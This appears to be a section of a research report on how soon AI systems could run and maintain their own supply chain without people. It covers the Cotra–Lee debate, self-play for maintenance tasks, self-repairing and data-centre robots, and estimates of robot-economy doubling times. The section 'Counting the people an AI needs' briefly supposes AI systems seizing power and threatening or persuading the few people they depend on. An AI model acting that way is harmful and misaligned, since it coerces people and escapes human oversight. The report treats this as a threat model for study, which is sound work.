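Cotra's first reply is that AI systems will probably have learned much of this knowledge before anyone needs them to work alone, because companies will profit from training them on it. Lee agrees that companies will want to build more chip factories, but suspects that most of the routine work in them is already automated. People still work there partly because machines break in unusual ways, and knowing how to fix them is the kind of expertise that is hardest to record.

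Her other reply is that future AI systems may learn well enough to manage without the missing knowledge. They could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. For a software task this might take minutes. In a chip factory, a batch may take three months to pass through all the steps, so an AI that learned only from finished chips could make about four rounds of corrections a year. If its existing chips lasted five to seven years, it would have 20 to 28 rounds before they wore out. It could learn considerably faster by running many batches at once and testing chips between steps, but higher intelligence would not make the factory itself run faster.

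Cotra's first reply is stronger if automation is gradual, since people can correct mistakes while the AI learns. If people disappeared suddenly, the AI would have only what it had already learned and whatever it could work out in time. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes ability from skill, pointing out that most people have hands capable of nearly any manual job but still need a long time to learn one.

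### Which of these tasks could use self-play?

AlphaGo Zero's method depended on rules or a simulator, fast resets, a clear result, a closed set of actions and a well-matched opponent. The table below compares five maintenance and supply tasks with those conditions. The comparison is this report's own analysis, and most of its judgements are untested.

| Task | Rules or simulator | Fast resets | Clear result | Closed set of actions | Matched opponent |
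|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving ore trucks around a mine | Good, but weaker for mud and rockfalls | Yes, in simulation | Mostly: ore delivered, crashes, delays | Yes | Other traffic, driven by copies |
| Diagnosing a cooling fault | Fair, for known kinds of fault | Yes, in simulation | Yes, if the program planted the fault | Mostly | A second agent that plants faults |
| Replacing a worn pump bearing | Poor for rust, friction and torn seals | No, on real pumps | Partly, since a bad fit may not show for months | No, if the robot has to improvise a tool | None that occurs naturally |
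| Sharing out scarce spare parts | Fair, if failure rates are known | Yes, in simulation | Only once someone has ranked the machines | Yes | None that occurs naturally |
| Restarting a chip factory | Poor, because much of the knowledge is undocumented | No | Yes: the share of chips that work | No | None |

Driving ore trucks is the job best suited to self-play. Drivers trained this way might develop conventions that other drivers wouldn't know, but that would do little harm in a mine without people, because every truck could run the same policy. New versions of the policy would still have to work alongside old ones, and the drivers would need practice on real ground.

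An AI could learn to diagnose faults through a contest like the one between Alice and Bob, the simulated robot arms. One agent would introduce a fault into a simulated cooling system, and a second would have to find it from the readings. To keep the faults solvable, the designer could reward the first agent only when a third agent finds the fault and the second doesn't. But neither of the competing agents will learn about faults that the simulation can't produce, such as a rat chewing through a cable if nobody has modelled it.

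A planner could learn to manage spare parts by practising against an opponent that chooses which machines break next. It would learn to survive very bad luck, but real breakdowns aren't chosen to cause the most trouble, so a planner trained only in this way might keep far too many parts in reserve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on realistic failure rates would probably work better, with an opponent added to test how the planner copes with emergencies.

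Self-play could only partly teach a robot to replace the bearing. One simulated arm could take a pump apart and another could put it back together, which would teach the order of the steps but much less about how a tight bearing feels as it slides into place. An article on Robohub argues that simulation can teach useful behaviour, but that robots also need to explore the real world through touch. A robot could practise on scrap pumps while other robots reset the test, but this would be slow, and it wouldn't be self-play because the robot would need no opponent.

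Self-play would help least with restarting a chip factory. Building a simulator accurate enough for practice requires knowing how each machine's settings affect the chips, which is largely the knowledge that would be missing.

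## How close are machines to running without people?

Robots can now change their own batteries, plug components into data-centre equipment and replace a dead part of their bodies with a spare. In each demonstration, people supplied the parts and usually helped in other ways too. Cotra thinks machines will more likely than not be able to manage without people within ten years, while Lee thinks they may never be able to.

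### Robots that look after themselves

UBTECH, a Chinese company that makes humanoid robots, says its Walker S2 can change its own battery within three minutes. Recharging a pack takes up to 90 minutes, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*, so the robot takes the empty pack out of its back, puts it in a charging station and fits one that is already charged. Previously, a person had to change the battery.

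Having a robot swap batteries removes one regular reason for a person to step in. People still have to install the charging station, supply it with electricity and replace packs that no longer hold a charge. A battery is also one of the easiest parts for a robot to change, because engineers designed both the pack and the robot for the job. Replacing a worn motor inside an elbow would be much harder.

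In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that can add and replace parts of their own bodies. Each part is a motorised bar that extends from 28 cm to 43 cm and has magnetic connectors at its ends. Alone, a bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle, three others formed a star, and the two shapes joined together. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

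In another test, the pyramid replaced its walking stick. It latched onto a loose bar, dropped the old one as if its battery had died, toppled over twice to get into position, and picked up the replacement.

A person steered the robots by keyboard in every physical experiment. Over 37 attempts at folding the pyramid, the researchers moved an obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the fold worked on the sixth try. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each in which the bars moved at random. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of them, but the pyramid never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that the pyramid would have appeared eventually, so the bars could "grow" without an operator. That may be true, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably less than about 0.15%.

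Like von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts, these robots build with ready-made parts. Each bar contains motors, batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. The experiment is therefore evidence that a robot can repair itself from a stock of parts, which would help an AI that relied on salvaged parts, but not that it can make the parts.

Wyder and colleagues want to replace the operator with learned controllers, but their simulator is too slow to train them. It is also inaccurate in places. The triangle crawled about six times as far per step in simulation as on the real carpet.

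### Robots in the data centre

Meta is testing robots for repair work in its data centres. Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*, summarises WIRED's report on the tests, which WIRED based on accounts from anonymous current and former employees. One robot arm switches servers off and on. In Iowa, two robots with two arms each have worked on network cables since June 2025, according to tbreak, and machines in Ohio are being tested on reseating loose components. A much simpler, finger-shaped device is already in regular use. It presses a computer's power button when a remote operator tells it to.

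People still supervise the cable work, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. They also open doors for the robots and guide them between buildings. The robots have trouble with cables on the floor, work more slowly than technicians, and spend time recharging. One technician told WIRED that, if the tests succeed, a robot could take over up to 80% of some people's work. Even if that estimate is right, somebody would have to be on site for the remaining 20%.

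Even a slow robot could shorten data-centre repairs if it were already in the room, since Microsoft Research says these repairs can take hours or days and need many technicians. In Microsoft's laboratory tests, one robot arm cleared tangled cables away from a port while a second plugged in a transceiver, a part that connects equipment to an optical cable. The tests used different random arrangements of cables, which is a better sign than success with a single arrangement.

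Other robots find faults, but people make the repairs. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* describes a data centre in Utah where four-legged robots look for overheating power units and failing cooling systems, then alert the technicians. In the example of the worn pump bearing, the robot dog can do the first step by reporting that the pump is hot, but a person still has to change the bearing.

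### Chip factories and humanoid production

The chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 humanoid robots for its semiconductor plants, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Airbus has agreed to buy some for aircraft assembly and calls the work an early test of the concept. MERICS says UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and tests. The Texas Instruments purchase shows a chipmaker's interest, but it isn't evidence that a humanoid can do a technician's job in a chip factory.

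Chip factories already use a lot of non-humanoid automation. Cotra and Lee both treat the amount of work left to automate as an open question. Cotra suggests finding out how much of the physical work machines already do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. She expects strong pressure to automate the rest because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet demand. Lee asks whether a factory would produce many more chips if machines replaced its workers. If not, the owner would save only their wages.

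Humanoid production has grown quickly from almost nothing. UBTECH has announced mass production of the Walker S2, with orders worth more than 800 million yuan. Cotra puts the industry's output at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but says they are not very useful yet. Sales figures are better evidence that companies can make the bodies than that the robots can replace workers. Making them also still takes people. Cotra says output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if people stopped working there.

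### Counting the people an AI needs

Cotra wants to track how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and with what skills. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to replace that guess with a detailed map of the whole supply chain, from mines and power stations to chip factories, showing what people and machines do at each step. Repeating the count would show how fast the number of people needed was falling.

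The number of people an AI depends on matters to her because AI systems might try to seize power. An AI that depends on a million people needs a functioning society, while one that depends on a few hundred might need only people it had threatened or persuaded.

The skills an AI needs from people matter as much as the number of people it needs. If it relies on 10,000 people, it can replace those who leave within days if they only have to follow instructions, but it may take years if they are experienced chip engineers. The number of people needed also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. A data centre could run for a month without anyone making new chips, but not for 20 years.

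One milestone short of full self-sufficiency is an AI that can direct unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, because the AI would need the knowledge but could rely on people for the physical work. He doubts that people would tolerate this, and hopes they wouldn't.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three further milestones by what would happen to output if people or machines disappeared. Suppose people and AI systems together make 1,000 chips a year, and people alone could make 300.

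| Milestone | Definition | In this example, AI systems alone could make |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing people no longer stops all output | At least a few chips |
| Parity | Removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing people | More than 300 |
| Supremacy | Removing people would raise output | More than 1,000 |

Adequacy could be enough for a very small self-sufficient population of AI systems. If they could make ten chips a year without people and maintain everything else the chips need, they could keep 60 chips running, assuming each chip lasted six years. Nearly all of today's AI systems would still shut down as their chips wore out. Cotra places supremacy well beyond the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

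### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast rests partly on AI systems automating AI research. She expects them to be able to do it without people within a couple of years, and to matter more to its progress than people a couple of years after that. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's, so the main remaining job would be to build enough robots. She expects companies to be automating physical work in the meantime. Her forecast also allows for small self-replicating machines, which she thinks might make ordinary robots unnecessary.

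Lee mainly argues that physical technology usually spreads more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he saw a delivery robot from the company Starship, a simple box on wheels, carrying lunches around a university. It worked, and he wrote that it seemed such robots would soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but the remaining errors took much longer to remove than anyone could have predicted.

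These examples are good evidence that a working prototype can be many years from widespread use, but weaker evidence about robots that make AI chips. Lee himself says that lunch delivery has thin profit margins, while companies already pay a great deal for more chips.

A large part of the disagreement comes down to how many robots an AI would need. Lee thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year. Ignoring robots that wear out, the total after n years is

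10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes one million in the seventh year, ten million in the tenth, 100 million in the fourteenth and one billion in the seventeenth. Cotra's ten years would therefore be just about enough if ten million robots were sufficient and the first good ones came out now. If the AI needed a billion, even uninterrupted doubling would be too slow for her forecast. Cotra refers to millions of robots for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee refers to replacing most human labour, so each forecast fits how much of the economy its author thinks would have to continue.

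Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years:

- Cotra would look for steady improvement in robot hands, rising production of humanoids, and robots of any kind taking over more of the work behind AI chips and power. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency later.
- Lee would change his mind if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands remained poor. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential.

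Cotra and Lee differ on specialised machines. Cotra counts a robot arm fixed to a factory floor as progress towards self-sufficiency if it replaces a worker. Lee expects such machines to do 95–99% of a job while a person does the rest, and thinks that arrangement could last a long time.

Meta's robots so far fit Lee's description quite well, since each does a narrow job while people open the doors. But general-purpose robotics has not stagnated, as Figure's home trials and the general AI agents in RoboColosseum show. Neither settles the question, because both are far from the reliability that unattended work requires.

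### How fast robot-run industry might grow

If robots could do all physical work, including making more robots, their numbers might grow very fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides this growth into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones that monitor their work. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that better-directed workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would raise output to roughly ten times today's level.

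In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a network of factories could make all the parts for more robots and factories. In the third stage, extremely small machines build things much faster than large ones can. Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour available might eventually double in days or weeks. Its main evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This is weak evidence, because robots would also have to build power stations, which flies and rats don't need.

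For the second stage, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. One starts from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of factories and equipment. If all that output became new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling every five months would mean finishing new factories in weeks, and rushing construction is expensive. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Forethought again estimates about a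 year or less.

Forethought's appendix ends with a slower estimated doubling time, "on the order of a few years", and Forethought describes the note's methods as rough. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed estimate from input-output tables. These are government records of what each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity and ore goes into aluminium. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using that year's production methods could double its output roughly every year.

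### The doubling calculation

A model economy with only two inputs, robot labour and electricity, shows how the method works. It has 200 robots and 100 small power stations.

| To build | Robot labour | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | Half a year of one robot's work | A quarter of one station's yearly output |
| One power station | One year of one robot's work | Half of one station's yearly output |

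The economy starts the year with 200 robots and 100 stations, which supply 200 robot-years of labour and 100 station-years of electricity over the year. Building 200 more robots takes 100 robot-years and 50 station-years, and building 100 more stations takes the rest. The economy then has 400 robots and 200 stations, and it doubles every year if it keeps putting all its labour and electricity into growth.

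Robots and stations have to grow at the same rate for this to continue. Binder's calculation finds the fastest such rate for hundreds of industries at once, using a method that von Neumann also worked out. Changing the assumptions in the small example changes the result considerably:

| Change to the example | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 year |
| A tenth of the robots and stations wear out each year | 90% | 1.1 years |
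| Half of all output goes to other uses | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Robots take ten times as long over every job | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Robots can't do one essential job | None without people | Never |

The fourth row applies once the mix has adjusted to 20 robots per station. The third row nearly matches Binder's estimate that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that investing much more would be pointless now, because nobody would be available to staff the extra factories.

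An economy also needs time to reach the right mix. If the example started with 200 robots but only ten power stations, it could build at most 20 stations in the first year, and 180 of the robots would be idle. Binder estimates that total production in the real economy would take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

### Chips, materials and building time

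The need for chips is a serious objection to these estimates. Binder answers that robots and chips would make up only a small share of total output, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. But a shortage of chips could still slow growth, even if each chip were cheap. Suppose every robot in the small example needs a chip, and the only chip factory can supply 50 a year for the next three years. The economy would then have 350 robots after three years instead of 1,600. The length of the shortage would depend on how fast AI systems could build and run new chip factories, and Lee expects undocumented knowledge to delay that work.

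Materials seem less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

Construction time matters more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. If a factory takes two years to build, the materials in it produce nothing while the rest of the economy could have grown fourfold. Binder says the economy he describes still doubles in well under two years when he includes such delays. Very short doubling times are harder to defend, because most of the equipment would be sitting idle in unfinished buildings.

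### The competence these estimates assume

Forethought and Binder both start from the assumption that AI can do the physical work, so their estimates are not evidence that AI will soon be able to do it. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to it.

He argues that such an AI could control robots. Some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. RoboColosseum offers some support, since its general AI agents matched specialised robot policies. But the people who operated remote-controlled machines had other people to repair the equipment.

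How soon a robot pays for itself depends heavily on its competence. Forethought's payback calculation assumes a robot that gets twice as much done per hour as an average worker, but Epoch AI reports that today's robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. A robot that took three times as long would have to work round the clock to match one worker's output. That work would be worth $40,000 a year, and the robot would take two and a half years to pay for itself. A robot that took ten times as long would need more than eight years, even if it never broke down and needed no supervision.

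Binder thinks that a few jobs robots can't do wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the people who had done the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Lee would probably reply that the last tasks are the hardest to automate, and that people have to be on site to do them. Binder's argument also doesn't show that machines could run without people, because an economy could grow twentyfold this way and still come to a halt if its remaining workers disappeared.
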